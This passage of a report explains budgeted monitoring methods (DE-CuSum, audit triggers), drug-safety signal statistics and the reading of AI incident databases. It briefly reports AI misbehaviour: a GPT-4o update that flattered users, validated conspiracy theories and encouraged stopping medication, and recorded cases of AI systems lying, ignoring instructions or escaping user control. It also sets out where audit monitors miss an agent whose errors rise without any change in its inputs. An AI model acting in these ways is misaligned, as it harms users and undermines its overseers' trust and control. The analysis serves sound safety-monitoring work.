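Suppose a product has 20,000 sessions a week, so 200 investigations cover 1% of them. A certain failure normally occurs in 1% of sessions, and the laboratory wants to know if that rate rises to 5%. The obvious approach is to investigate every hundredth session and run an ordinary CUSUM on the results.

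Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, propose a better method, called DE-CuSum. It uses the same running total, where a session with the failure adds ln(5%/1%), or 1.61, and a clean session subtracts 0.041. An ordinary CUSUM would reset a negative total to zero, but DE-CuSum keeps it negative and adds a small amount μ for each session that is not investigated. The next investigation happens when the total is back at zero.

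With μ set to 0.00025, a clean session is followed by a pause of 165 sessions. A failure lifts the total to 1.61, and the staff then investigate every session until the total either reaches the alarm threshold or falls below zero again. Falling below zero takes about 40 clean sessions in a row. While the failure rate is normal, the staff investigate an average of one session per hundred. This is the same number of investigations as with fixed-rate sampling, but about 40% of them come just after the laboratory has found a failure.

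The alarm threshold sets the false-alarm rate and μ sets the share of sessions investigated, and the laboratory can choose the two separately. An optional floor on the total limits the length of any pause. Banerjee and Veeravalli proved that, for a fixed share of sessions investigated, DE-CuSum's worst-case delay approaches that of a CUSUM using every session as the false-alarm rate approaches zero. DE-CuSum also did much better in their numerical tests than skipping sessions at random. It assumes the laboratory knows the failure rate before and after the change. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014) extends it to changes of unknown size. The extended method schedules observations for the change that is hardest to detect and uses the best-fitting failure rate to decide when to raise the alarm.

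Many laboratories have both an inexpensive check, such as an AI reviewer, and an expensive one, such as a human investigator. *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) gives the example of a battery-powered intruder alarm with a motion sensor and a camera that is more accurate but uses more power. The paper's method starts with the more accurate check. When the running total of evidence falls below zero, the method multiplies the shortfall by a chosen factor and switches to the less accurate check. A larger factor keeps it on that check for longer. It returns to the more accurate check when evidence from the less accurate one lifts the total above zero, or after a set number of observations with the less accurate one, whichever comes first. Only the more accurate check can raise the alarm.

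The laboratory can meet any limit on how often it uses investigators, and the worst-case delay in detecting a change stays within a constant of the delay if investigators checked all the time. This depends on the AI reviewer also being able to detect the change. If the AI reviewer misses the new failure completely, investigators return only when the limit on consecutive AI reviews is reached, so the laboratory should keep that limit short.

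### The wait for the next audit

All these methods have to wait between looks. If a change comes just after an audit, no rule that relies on past audits can react before the next one. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proved how much this costs. Let τ be the highest acceptable failure rate, r the rate after the change, and b the share of rounds that the laboratory can afford to audit in normal times, where each session is a round. For any rule that chooses its audits only from past audit results, the worst-case delay, by Lorden's criterion, is at least about

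(ln A) / kl(r, τ) + 1/b

The quantity A controls false alarms: while the failure rate is acceptable, the probability of an alarm within the first m rounds is at most m/A. The divergence, which measures the average evidence from one audit, is

kl(r, τ) = r × ln(r/τ) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − τ))

With τ at 1%, r at 5%, b at 1% and A at 10,000, the divergence is 0.0413. The laboratory needs about 9.21/0.0413, or 223, rounds of evidence plus a wait of 100 rounds, for a total of about 323 rounds. Fixed-rate sampling collects only one result per hundred rounds, so it takes about 22,300 rounds to collect the same 223 results.

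DE-CuSum takes roughly 4,300 rounds with the settings above, which is between these figures. Even after the failure rate has risen to 5%, most single audits find a clean session and lead to another pause. On average, the laboratory goes through about 25 pauses of 165 sessions each before it finds enough failures in a run of audits to reach the threshold.

The 323 rounds are only an illustration, because Cao's theorem is asymptotic. The full 1/b term holds as b shrinks towards zero if A is at least 1/b⁵ (ten billion at a 1% budget), or as A grows if b shrinks in proportion to 1/ln A. In both cases, the simple sum leaves out smaller terms. Nobody knows whether any rule based on past audits can achieve the bound, so the best possible delay could be well above it.

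An A of 10,000 is also lax, because fixed-rate sampling would take longer to detect the change than its guaranteed mean time to false alarm. With A at one million, the sum is about 435 rounds, and fixed-rate sampling takes about 33,500 rounds.

A limit on the mean time to false alarm isn't enough for the result. Cao describes an absurd monitor that either audits everything, with probability b, or raises an alarm in the first round. On average it stays within the budget, and a high enough threshold when it audits everything makes its mean time to false alarm as long as required. It also avoids the wait, but at a 1% budget it raises a false alarm immediately 99% of the time. Anyone buying or approving a monitor should therefore ask for the chance of a false alarm within a stated period as well as the mean.

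The theorem's budget applies only to normal times, so after a change the rule may audit every session. For the product in the example, this would mean 223 investigations in under two hours, but the staff can do only 200 a week. If routine audits already take up all their time, no scheduling rule can collect 223 results in less than eight days, and fixed-rate sampling takes about that long.

Adaptive rules help when the laboratory has spare capacity. Suppose it normally runs 20 investigations a week on this product and can raise that to 200 when something looks wrong. Fixed-rate sampling at 20 a week would take about 11 weeks to detect the rise, while DE-CuSum would take about three.

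### Using free information to start the audits

Some information about a session is available without an audit, such as the language of the request, the tools the agent used and the length of the task. Cao calls such information free covariates and uses it to decide when to audit. The monitor compares each block of recent inputs with normal traffic. If a block looks unusual, the laboratory audits everything in the next block. The alarm still depends only on audit results, so unusual inputs alone can't set it off. When a harmful change also shifts the inputs clearly enough, this method removes almost all of the wait, saving at least about 1/b rounds.

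Cao tested the method on a model that predicts income from US survey records. The model was trained on data from California, where its error rate was 17.1%, and the highest acceptable error rate was 20.1%. The test then switched to records from another state. In South Dakota the error rate was 27.8%, and the delays with a 1% budget were as follows.

| How the monitor chose records to check | Average rounds to the alarm |
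|---|---|
| Every record | about 880 |
| Unusual inputs | about 1,160 |
| Past results, best of three rules similar to DE-CuSum | about 3,970 |
| Random 1% | about 82,900 |

The input trigger's advantage grew as checks became scarcer. Across three states with harmful shifts, the best rule based on past results took about 3.5 times as long as the input trigger with a 1% budget, and 12 to 13 times as long with a 0.2% budget. The comparison favours the rules based on past results, because Cao picked the fastest of three such rules after seeing the results. The pattern was the same in three more states on a second task, predicting travel times.

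The method fails when errors rise and the inputs stay the same. To simulate this, Cao kept the Californian records but switched the model's result between right and wrong on a random 15% of them. With a 1% budget, the input trigger missed the change in 153 of 500 runs, each lasting 200,000 rounds. A rule based on past results detected it every time, after about 4,900 rounds on average. An agent that begins to misbehave on ordinary tasks would also make more errors without any change in the inputs. Cao proves that using the inputs can't eliminate the delay before detection in such cases.

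Splitting the budget between the two methods covers both situations. The combination took about 9,600 rounds to detect the change that did not affect the inputs, roughly twice as long as using the whole budget on past results. For the changes that did shift the inputs, it was almost exactly as fast as the input trigger.

A harmless shift can use up the whole budget. Washington, DC, differs from California about as much as South Dakota does, but the model was more accurate there, with an error rate of 14.9%. The trigger could not detect this and requested 99.8% of the answers, because the 1% budget was guaranteed only for Californian data. Cao reduced the problem with a version that accepts the new inputs as normal once enough audits have found no problem. This version checked about 2% of the DC records overall and detected harmful shifts just as quickly, but Cao tested it only on the income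 task.

For the laboratory, the equivalent of Washington might be a large new customer in an unfamiliar industry. At 20,000 sessions a week, auditing every session would use up the week's 200 investigations in less than two hours, leaving nobody to look at alerts. A fixed limit on triggered audits, perhaps 50 a week, prevents this. The limit slows detection when the unusual inputs turn out to be dangerous, but it doesn't weaken the protection against false alarms.

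## How drug-safety agencies find signals in reports without a denominator

A laboratory can audit its own sessions, but a drug regulator can't check on everyone who took a medicine. It relies heavily on spontaneous reports, which patients, doctors and manufacturers send in when somebody falls ill after taking a drug. Hardly anyone reports having taken a pill and felt fine, and many people who do fall ill tell nobody. Twelve reports of liver failure could therefore come from a thousand patients or from ten million. (MaxSPRT, the vaccine-monitoring method described earlier, needs an expected number of cases, which these reports alone can't provide.)

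Reports also arrive faster than anyone can read them. EudraVigilance, the European Union's database, received nearly 1.8 million in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). That year, the agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, and its risk committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, 27 of which came from national regulators.

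In drug safety, a signal is information about a reaction that a medicine may have caused and that deserves further investigation. It is a hypothesis that investigators may well reject. Software finds most candidates by searching for statistical patterns. The agency calls such a pattern a "signal of disproportionate reporting", but this report calls it only an alert. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* stresses that such a pattern is a statistical finding and doesn't imply that the drug caused the reaction.

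### Comparing reports with other reports

Since agencies can't compare cases with users, they compare reports about one product with reports about all the others. They look for disproportionality, which means that a kind of event makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about others. Suppose a small database contains these reports:

| | Reports naming the event | Other reports | Total |
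|---|---|---|---|
| The product | a = 12 | b = 388 | 400 |
| All other products | c = 30 | d = 5,970 | 6,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 3% / 0.5% = 6

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = about 6.2

The two are nearly equal when the event appears in only a small fraction of reports. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses the ROR, as Postigo explains in *EVDAS training for Marketing Authorisation Holders*, a course for drug companies.

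Two other statistics start from the number of reports to expect if the product and the event had nothing to do with each other. The event appears in 42 of the 6,400 reports and the product in 400, so the expected count is

E = 400 × 42 / 6,400 = about 2.6

The information component (IC) is the logarithm, to base 2, of the observed count divided by the expected one. A common version adds 0.5 to each:

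IC = log₂[(12 + 0.5) / (2.625 + 0.5)] = log₂ 4 = 2

An IC of 0 means the event appears about as often as expected, and each additional point doubles the ratio of observed to expected reports. Without the added halves, the ratio here would be 4.6. That is lower than the PRR because the expected count includes the product's own reports, which make up a large part of this small database.

The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), which the statistician William DuMouchel introduced, treats every combination of product and event as having an unknown true ratio λ. The software first estimates how these ratios vary across the whole database, usually as a mixture of two gamma distributions. It then updates that distribution with the observed count for one combination and takes the geometric mean of the result:

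EBGM = exp(E[ln λ | data])

Agencies and companies often use EB05, the value that λ exceeds with 95% probability. The EBGM and EB05 both depend on the rest of the database, so a single table is not enough to calculate them. If the database gave the same starting distribution as the IC formula above (a gamma distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5), the EBGM would be about 3.8 and EB05 about 2.3.

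None of these figures is an estimate of risk. A PRR of 6 doesn't mean the product makes the event six times as likely. If a product doubled the rate of every side effect, and people reported them all in the same way, each event's share of its reports would stay the same, so the PRR wouldn't change. A product's other side effects can also hide a real problem. If the product above caused so much nausea that it had 4,000 reports instead of 400, the same 12 reports would give a PRR of 0.6.

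### Why small counts need shrinkage

Suppose that in a database of 6.4 million reports, 400 name a particular product and 160 name a particular event. The expected number naming both by chance is 0.01, so a single such report is 100 times the expected count. Ratios this high can still arise by chance because a large database contains many product-event combinations. If a million of them each had an expected count of 0.01, about 10,000 would get at least one report by chance, about 50 would get two or more, and probably none would get three or more.

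Adding 0.5 to both counts pulls these extreme ratios towards 1, which statisticians call shrinkage. The lower limit in the table is the bottom of the 95% credibility interval for the IC, calculated from the same gamma distribution.

| Observed reports | Expected | Plain ratio | Ratio after shrinkage | IC | Lower limit of IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 | 1.6 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 200 | 4.9 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
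| 3 | 0.01 | 300 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Shrinkage cuts the first ratio from 100 to 2.9 but hardly changes the last one, which is based on more evidence. With this formula, one or two reports can never raise the lower limit above zero, however small the expected count. An alert rule that requires a lower limit above zero therefore requires at least three reports.

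The ROR has no such protection. For the single report above, the ROR would be about 100, with a lower 95% confidence limit of about 14, so a rule that required only a lower limit above 1 would raise an alert. Rules based on the PRR or ROR therefore need a separate minimum number of reports.

### Where the usual thresholds came from

The customary thresholds are still in use. *Risk of drug-related aggression in pediatric populations*, for example, applies a version of all four. The table shows the results for the product above, and for the same product if only 6 of its 400 reports named the event. The EB05 figures again use the simple starting distribution.

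| Usual rule for an alert | 12 reports | 6 reports |
|---|---|---|
| PRR at least 2, chi-squared at least 4, at least 3 reports | PRR 6, chi-squared 36: alert | PRR 3, chi-squared 6.7: alert |
| Lower limit of ROR above 1, at least 3 reports | 3.1: alert | 1.3: alert |
| Lower limit of IC above 0 | 1.1: alert | −0.1: no alert |
| EB05 at least 2 | 2.3: alert | 1.1: no alert |

The PRR rule goes back to a 2001 paper by Stephen Evans and colleagues. Its chi-squared threshold of 4 is close to 3.84, the conventional 5% significance level for a single test, although agencies repeatedly test very large numbers of combinations. *Evaluation and study of adverse reactions to imiglucerase* traces the IC rule to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the World Health Organization's global database of reports. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) helped establish the EB05 rule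 in the early 2000s. All these thresholds are round numbers or statistical conventions, and none reflects the consequences of a missed reaction or an unnecessary investigation.

Researchers also disagree about how to combine the four tests. *Post-marketing safety surveillance and signal characterization of the novel dissociative steroid Vamorolone* requires a drug-event pair to pass all four. *Venous Thromboembolism and Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma* relies mainly on the reporting odds ratio (ROR). The product in the example, with six reports, would raise an alert under the second approach but not the first.

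Agencies acknowledge that workload affects the choice of threshold. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) warns that very low thresholds can produce more alerts than reviewers can manage, while very high ones delay or prevent the discovery of real reactions. According to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, PROTECT, a European research project on drug safety, similarly concluded that the choice can depend on the balance between early detection, the number of signals and the resources available.

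*PRR*, a manual page for the statistical language R, describes a function that makes the trade-off explicit by letting the user choose the number of signals as the decision rule. This applies the capacity rule described earlier to drug reports.

### What tests of the thresholds found

Researchers usually test these rules on past data by checking whether they would have flagged side effects that regulators later accepted. The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) looked at 191 products whose official information gained 532 adverse reactions between September 2003 and March 2007. The rule it tested required at least three reports and a lower confidence limit of the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) above 1.

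Of the 405 reactions that counted as medically important, the rule would have found 217 (54%) an average of 2.45 years before the usual methods did. It found 79 later than the usual methods and missed 109 during the study. Reviewers would have had to assess 1,561 alerts, or about seven for each reaction found early. That is little work for more than two years' warning, but the average leaves out the reactions that the rule found late or missed. The study concluded that agencies should use statistics to supplement their established methods, not replace them.

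PROTECT then compared 15 rules, based on five statistics, in seven databases run by companies and national and international organisations. No statistic was best overall. *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance* (Candore, 2016) reports that changing the threshold altered performance much more than changing the statistic did. With suitable thresholds, the ROR could match any of the other statistics, so an agency can choose whichever is easiest to run and explain.

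To make the criteria stricter, the EMA's guideline recommends raising the minimum number of reports and leaving the threshold for the ratio's lower confidence limit at 1. Ratios in reports tend to be higher for reactions with a higher relative risk in formal studies, so a stricter ratio could exclude real reactions that a drug makes only somewhat more common. A rule that used the lower confidence limit alone performed better than one that added a minimum for the ratio itself, which is evidence against the traditional requirement of a PRR of at least 2.

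Candore gives the results of raising the minimum count in EudraVigilance:

| Minimum reports | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40.6% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 35.6% | 15.3% |

For every 1,000 known reactions, these figures imply about 3,690 alerts at the lower minimum (406 true) and about 2,330 at the higher one (356 true). The higher minimum removes about 1,360 alerts, of which only 50, or about 3.7%, are true, so an agency short of reviewers loses relatively little by leaving them unread. An earlier analysis by the agency's statisticians, using the PRR, found a similar loss of true signals (12%) but a smaller reduction in false ones (25%).

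In these tests, a "false" alert is one that doesn't match a reaction on the reference list. Some of these alerts may point to real reactions that nobody has confirmed yet, so true precision could be higher. The EMA advises using such figures mainly to compare methods within one database at one time, and it expects organisations to test their rules on their own data.

More complicated statistics may also help less than they seem to. *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (Haguinet, Painter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets reports of similar events strengthen each other, with more weight for more closely related terms. Standard methods count reports of swollen eyelids and of swelling around the eyes separately, for example, even though they might describe the same reaction.

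Haguinet and colleagues tested the new method on US reports about 69 drugs, using later changes to the drugs' labels as the reference. It found 57% of the reactions, compared with 50% for the ordinary IC, and found them five months sooner on average. But judging by the published figures, the false-positive rate also rose, from about 25% to 32%. A lower threshold for the ordinary IC might have achieved some of the same improvement. The case for the new method is stronger for recently launched drugs and at stricter thresholds, where they report that it performed better.

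### Lower thresholds for newer products

Precision falls as a drug spends longer on the market, probably because investigators find the common reactions early and fewer real ones are left to discover. The same ratio is therefore weaker evidence of an undiscovered side effect for an older drug, just as the same monitor score is weaker evidence of an incident when the base rate is lower.

The EMA requires at least three reports for an alert on most products on its additional-monitoring list, which includes many new medicines, and at least five for other products. For children, who generate fewer reports, the minimums are two and three respectively. A paediatric alert also requires the reporting odds ratio (ROR) to be significantly higher among children than among everyone else, so that the agency doesn't flag the same reaction again in every age group.

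The drug company GSK used a trend rule that normally required an EB05 of at least 2 but accepted 1.5 for newer products, according to the supplement to *Optimising Pharmacovigilance Efficiency with MLIT (Machine Learning for Intelligent Triage)* by Ciccarelli, Mahaux and colleagues. The new EB05 also had to be higher than the EB95, the corresponding upper limit, from six months earlier, so only a clear increase triggered the rule. GSK later stopped using it.

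Lower thresholds for new products also make sense under the cost rule, because an early warning can protect more future patients and reviewers have less experience with the drug. But thresholds of three and five are conventions, and an agency with twice as many reviewers could reasonably choose lower ones.

### How reports mislead

Reports about one product can hide a problem with another by raising the expected count, an effect called **masking**. Suppose the database in the example gains 600 reports about a different drug, and 300 of them name the same event because it is a well-known side effect of that drug. The event's share among the other products rises from 0.5% to 5%, so the first product's PRR falls from 6 to 0.6 and its alert disappears, even though its own reports haven't changed.

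The usual check for masking is to repeat the analysis with a different comparison group. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, methylphenidate had no strong signals, but this might have been because it accounted for 51.3% of the reports used for comparison. The researchers repeated the analysis using reports about children taking all kinds of drugs, and methylphenidate still had no strong signals, so masking was probably not the explanation. According to the paper, serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events.

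News stories, lawsuits and patient-support programmes can lead people to report events they would otherwise have ignored, which is called stimulated reporting. If a news story about an event doubles the number of reports that name both the event and the product, from 12 to 24, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) rises from 6 to almost 12.

Publicity about the product in general is less harmful, because it raises all the product's reports together, but it can still cause an alert. In the version of the example where 6 of 400 reports named the event, the IC rule raised no alert. If publicity doubles both numbers, to 12 of 800, the PRR is still 3, but the larger count narrows the uncertainty and the lower limit of the IC rises to about 0.3. The rule now raises an alert, although the event's share of the drug's reports has not changed.

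Something similar may happen on a large scale during a vaccination campaign. In *Optimizing Signal Management in a Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System*, Dong, Bate and colleagues (2023) describe how reports to the US vaccine database surged after COVID-19 vaccines were introduced, and cite evidence that extreme increases in reports come with more statistical alerts. Litigation also stimulates reports, so the EMA leaves cases from litigation out of the ROR, though its reviewers can still read them when they evaluate a signal.

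A patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same patient's illness. If nobody notices the duplicates, that one illness is enough to meet a three-report minimum. The EMA merges the duplicates it finds into a single master case.

Niklas Norén, head of research at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, points out in the centre's *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1* that failing to remove a duplicate report wastes some reviewers' time, while deleting an important report by mistake could delay or prevent the discovery of a signal. The centre's database has 42 million reports, far too many to compare by hand. Norén also describes duplicate detectors that flagged nearly all the true duplicates, but also so many false ones that reviewers grew numb and missed duplicates the software had correctly flagged.

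**Confounding.** A drug for heart disease will be named in reports of heart attacks even if it prevents them, because its users already have heart disease. One remedy is to compare the drug only with others for the same disease. *Co-Occurrence Patterns of Symptom and Functional Burden Associated with Tofacitinib and Upadacitinib* uses only reports about patients with rheumatoid arthritis, so arthritis symptoms appear both in reports about the drug and in the comparison reports, and can't cause an alert on their own. In the running example, if 3% of the reports about similar drugs also named the event, the product's PRR against those drugs would be 1.

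But narrow comparisons make masking more likely. If every drug in a class causes the same reaction, comparing them with each other will hide it. For this reason, the EMA's guideline recommends analysing particular groups of patients alongside the whole database. For routine screening, the agency calculates the ROR separately for Europe, North America, Japan, the rest of Asia and the rest of the world, and a combination raises an alert if it meets the criteria in any one region. In the agency's trials, analysing regions and other subgroups separately tended to improve both sensitivity and precision despite the extra tests, although the gains were smaller when a combination needed at least five reports to raise an alert.

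### Events that reviewers always check

Some events are so often caused by medicines, or so serious, that agencies don't wait for a statistical pattern. The EMA keeps a list of "designated medical events", including acute pancreatitis, and alerts a reviewer to every new report of one, even if it is the only report. In the cost rule's terms, these are events for which either the probability that a drug is responsible or the loss from missing it is unusually high.

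In Candore's figures, about 15.4% of the combinations the list flagged were known reactions, almost the same precision as the statistical rule with a minimum of five reports. Among the flagged combinations for which that rule raised no alert, 14.2% were known reactions, so the list found problems that the statistics missed without lowering the quality of the reviewers' queue.

Reports of deaths were much less informative. The EMA also highlights fatal cases of medically important events, but only 5.4% of those combinations were known reactions, and 2.4% among those with no statistical alert. A death makes an event more serious but is weak evidence that a drug caused it, since many patients were already very ill. The agency still prioritizes these reports and accepts many false alerts because it considers a missed reaction especially harmful.

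A statistical alert normally counts only if the event is on a separate, longer list of "important medical events", so reviewers don't spend their time on mild headaches. Candore reports that the revised system as a whole, with its new thresholds, regional comparisons and lists, reduced the number of highlighted combinations from 134,396 to 74,707, while the number of validated signals rose from three to seven. The reduction in work is clear, but such a small increase in signals could easily be chance.

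Reviewers then look at details that the ratios leave out. The EMA's screening reports show whether a reaction returned when a patient took the drug again, whether a medication error occurred, and whether a case appears in the medical literature. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has automated part of this work with vigiRank, a model whose rankings also depend on how complete the reports are and how widely they are spread geographically. A few detailed reports from several countries can therefore rank above a larger number of vague ones from a single country.

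### Machine-learned triage at GSK

Most alerts don't lead to an investigation. They concern side effects already on the label, symptoms of the patient's disease or terms too vague to be useful, and a reviewer has to give a reason for closing each one. In a 2026 study, Ciccarelli and colleagues at GSK trained a machine-learning model to suggest that reason from the alert statistics, details of the individual cases and the reviewers' previous decisions about the same drug and event. The version for drugs was trained on 15,393 decisions and about 2.9 million case reports.

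From April to July 2025, reviewers responsible for 17 drugs tried the model on 1,488 new alerts. They closed 84% with the model's first suggestion and another 11% with its second or third. They estimated it saved them about 10 hours, or 27% of their triage time. That implies roughly 37 hours in all, or about a minute and a half per alert.

The agreement figure is less impressive than it looks, because the reviewers investigated only two of the 1,488 alerts. A program that recommended closing every alert would have agreed with them 99.9% of the time on whether to investigate. The model ranked investigation second for one of the two alerts, which was about the skin condition rosacea, and did not include it in its top three suggestions for the other. It ranked investigation first for four other alerts, all of which the reviewers closed.

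In an earlier test on past decisions, the model correctly picked out 21 of the 30 alerts that reviewers had investigated. Of the nine it missed, two were reviewers' mistakes and seven turned out not to be valid signals. Neither of the two investigations in the 2025 trial led to a validated signal or a label change. The model's misses therefore did no known harm, but the trial contained no real signal to test whether the model would have caught one.

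The model also did worse on new alerts. Its first suggestion matched the reviewer's decision for only 57% of the 75 alerts that appeared for the first time, and one of its top three suggestions matched for 88%. This is a serious limitation because an unknown side effect will first appear as a new alert, with no previous decision for the model to learn from.

The model is better suited to repeated alerts. It exposed three that reviewers had closed with "insufficient information", although they had previously attributed the event to other causes and had received only one or two new reports since. The safety teams confirmed that these closures were human errors. GSK could save much of the reviewers' time by using the model to speed up the review of repeated alerts, while having people examine every first-time alert without relying on the model's suggestion.

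## Reading AI incident reports without knowing how many people were exposed

A regulator could apply the drug-safety ratios to AI incidents by replacing the drug with a model version and the adverse event with a type of harm. If 3% of the reports about one version involved deleted files, compared with 0.5% of the reports about all others, the proportional reporting ratio would again be 6. The calculation is the same, but reports about AI systems are much harder to sort and compare than reports about medicines.

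An AI model version may be replaced before enough reports accumulate, whereas a drug can stay on the market unchanged for decades. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained online that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, recount that OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Analysts who treat every version as a new product will often have too few reports, but averaging across versions may hide a problem that lasted only a week.

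Drug agencies also sort reactions with a shared medical dictionary, and AI has no equivalent. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of the harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU's AI Act, though ten incidents is a tiny sample. MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify incidents, and the team plans to reclassify the whole collection with a newer model, so the count for a type of harm could change even if no new incidents are added.

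A general-purpose model also has far more uses than a pill. People use the same chatbot to write code, understand test results and feel less lonely, so the number of coding sessions is the wrong denominator for reports about self-harm. A companion app will probably attract more of those reports than a coding tool even if both respond equally well to people in distress, much as a heart drug attracts reports of heart attacks.

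### What the public databases contain

Most public records of AI incidents start with press reports. The AI Incident Database's editors number each incident, and those numbers had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026, according to the database's home page, compared with 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The pace seems to be quickening. The editors added 101 numbers from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*), 148 from May to July 2026, and about 210 more by mid-November.

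Daniel Atherton, who writes these summaries, warns against reading them that way. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that reports of manipulated election videos there prompted a search through older local coverage. A disproportionality rule would have flagged Kosovo immediately because of an editor's research project. The same batch includes events from as early as 2020. Entries also differ in size. One covers a single extortion call that cost a man $13,000, and another more than 8,000 Discord users whom automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake.

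The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is more than ten times larger, with about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. It draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Some of the difference arises because the monitor also counts warnings. Five of the nine entries at the top of its list for 2 December 2026 were warnings, including one from Elon Musk about human extinction and one from the Greek prime minister to students about deepfakes.

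The monitor can also undercount, because a single entry can cover many cases. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is one entry for over 300 cases of AI systems escaping user control, lying or ignoring instructions. An observatory funded by the UK's AI Security Institute recorded those cases in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June.

Journalists' choices about what to cover shape both collections. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that databases built on media coverage over-represent large companies from the English-speaking world. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and concluded that such records favour sudden, alarming events that reach court. A child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may never produce an event that anyone could report.

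News coverage can increase while harm decreases. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research showing that news attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017, although these accidents became less frequent.

The OECD partly adjusts for this by dividing incidents by all AI news, and reports that incidents have fallen as a share of that news. This corrects for some of the growth in media interest, but the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI. If stories about AI companies' stock prices double, the incident share falls even though people are no safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, so a surge in one theme lowers the others' shares, much like masking in drug reports.

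### Three ways to double a count

Rising counts from these databases often reach the public as evidence of growing danger. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reported that AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Both Abraham and colleagues and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* split such a count into three factors:

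expected reports = exposure × true rate × probability of reporting

The incident count is the product of three factors, so doubling any one of them doubles the count. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, the true rate is the share of those uses that cause harm, and the third factor is the chance that a harmful event is recorded.

| | Uses | True rate | Harmful events | Chance of a report | Reports |
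|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Use doubles | 20 million | 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| The system becomes twice as harmful | 10 million | 2 in 100,000 | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Publicity doubles reporting | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 40% | 40 |

Only the third row suggests a fault in a new version, which the developer should perhaps withdraw. In the second row, the system is as safe per use as before but harms twice as many people, which may still call for a response. In the last row, the only change is that more people are filing reports. The count also doubles if all three factors each rise by 26%.

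A steady count can be equally misleading. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, predicts that reporters will lose interest in individual cases as AI becomes routine. If use doubled and the chance of a report halved, the count would stay at 20 while harmful events rose from 100 to 200. The paper also notes that public attention has grown along with use, so their effects are hard to separate from the counts alone.

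Small counts can also double by chance. If six reports fall at random into two equal periods, the later period has about a one-in-three chance of getting four or more. With 60 reports, its chance of getting 40 or more is below 1%.

*A pragmatic classification framework* uses the example of US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Matching entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025 in the AI Incident Database, and from 8 to 77 in the OECD's monitor. To estimate exposure, the paper starts with OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning and applies it to all the main chatbots, which gives 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. It then uses OpenAI's data on how its models responded to estimate that there were about 2.4 million bad responses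 in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

On these estimates, the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%, although the total number of bad responses grew. The sixfold rise in the AI Incident Database would then break down into three times the exposure, 0.56 times the true rate and 3.6 times the probability of reporting. The last figure is the number needed to make the three factors multiply to six, so it also includes the effect of any quirks in the records, such as three of the 12 entries being safety tests by outsiders. When the researchers removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD's 77 entries, only three individual cases remained.

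Their estimate of the true rate is also uncertain, because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, exposure grew while harm per conversation fell or held steady in 59% of simulations. Both rose in 10%, and the trend was too weak to classify in 32%.

### Comparing who reports with who uses the system

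A developer that doesn't know the true incident rate or the chance that an incident gets reported can still learn something from who sends the reports. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) proposes testing whether a group, such as women over 65 or the users of one model version, accounts for a larger share of the reports about a system than of its users. The developer needs to know the make-up of the user population but not its size.

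Let μ⁰ be the group's share of users and μ its share of reports. The test looks for evidence that

μ > β × μ⁰

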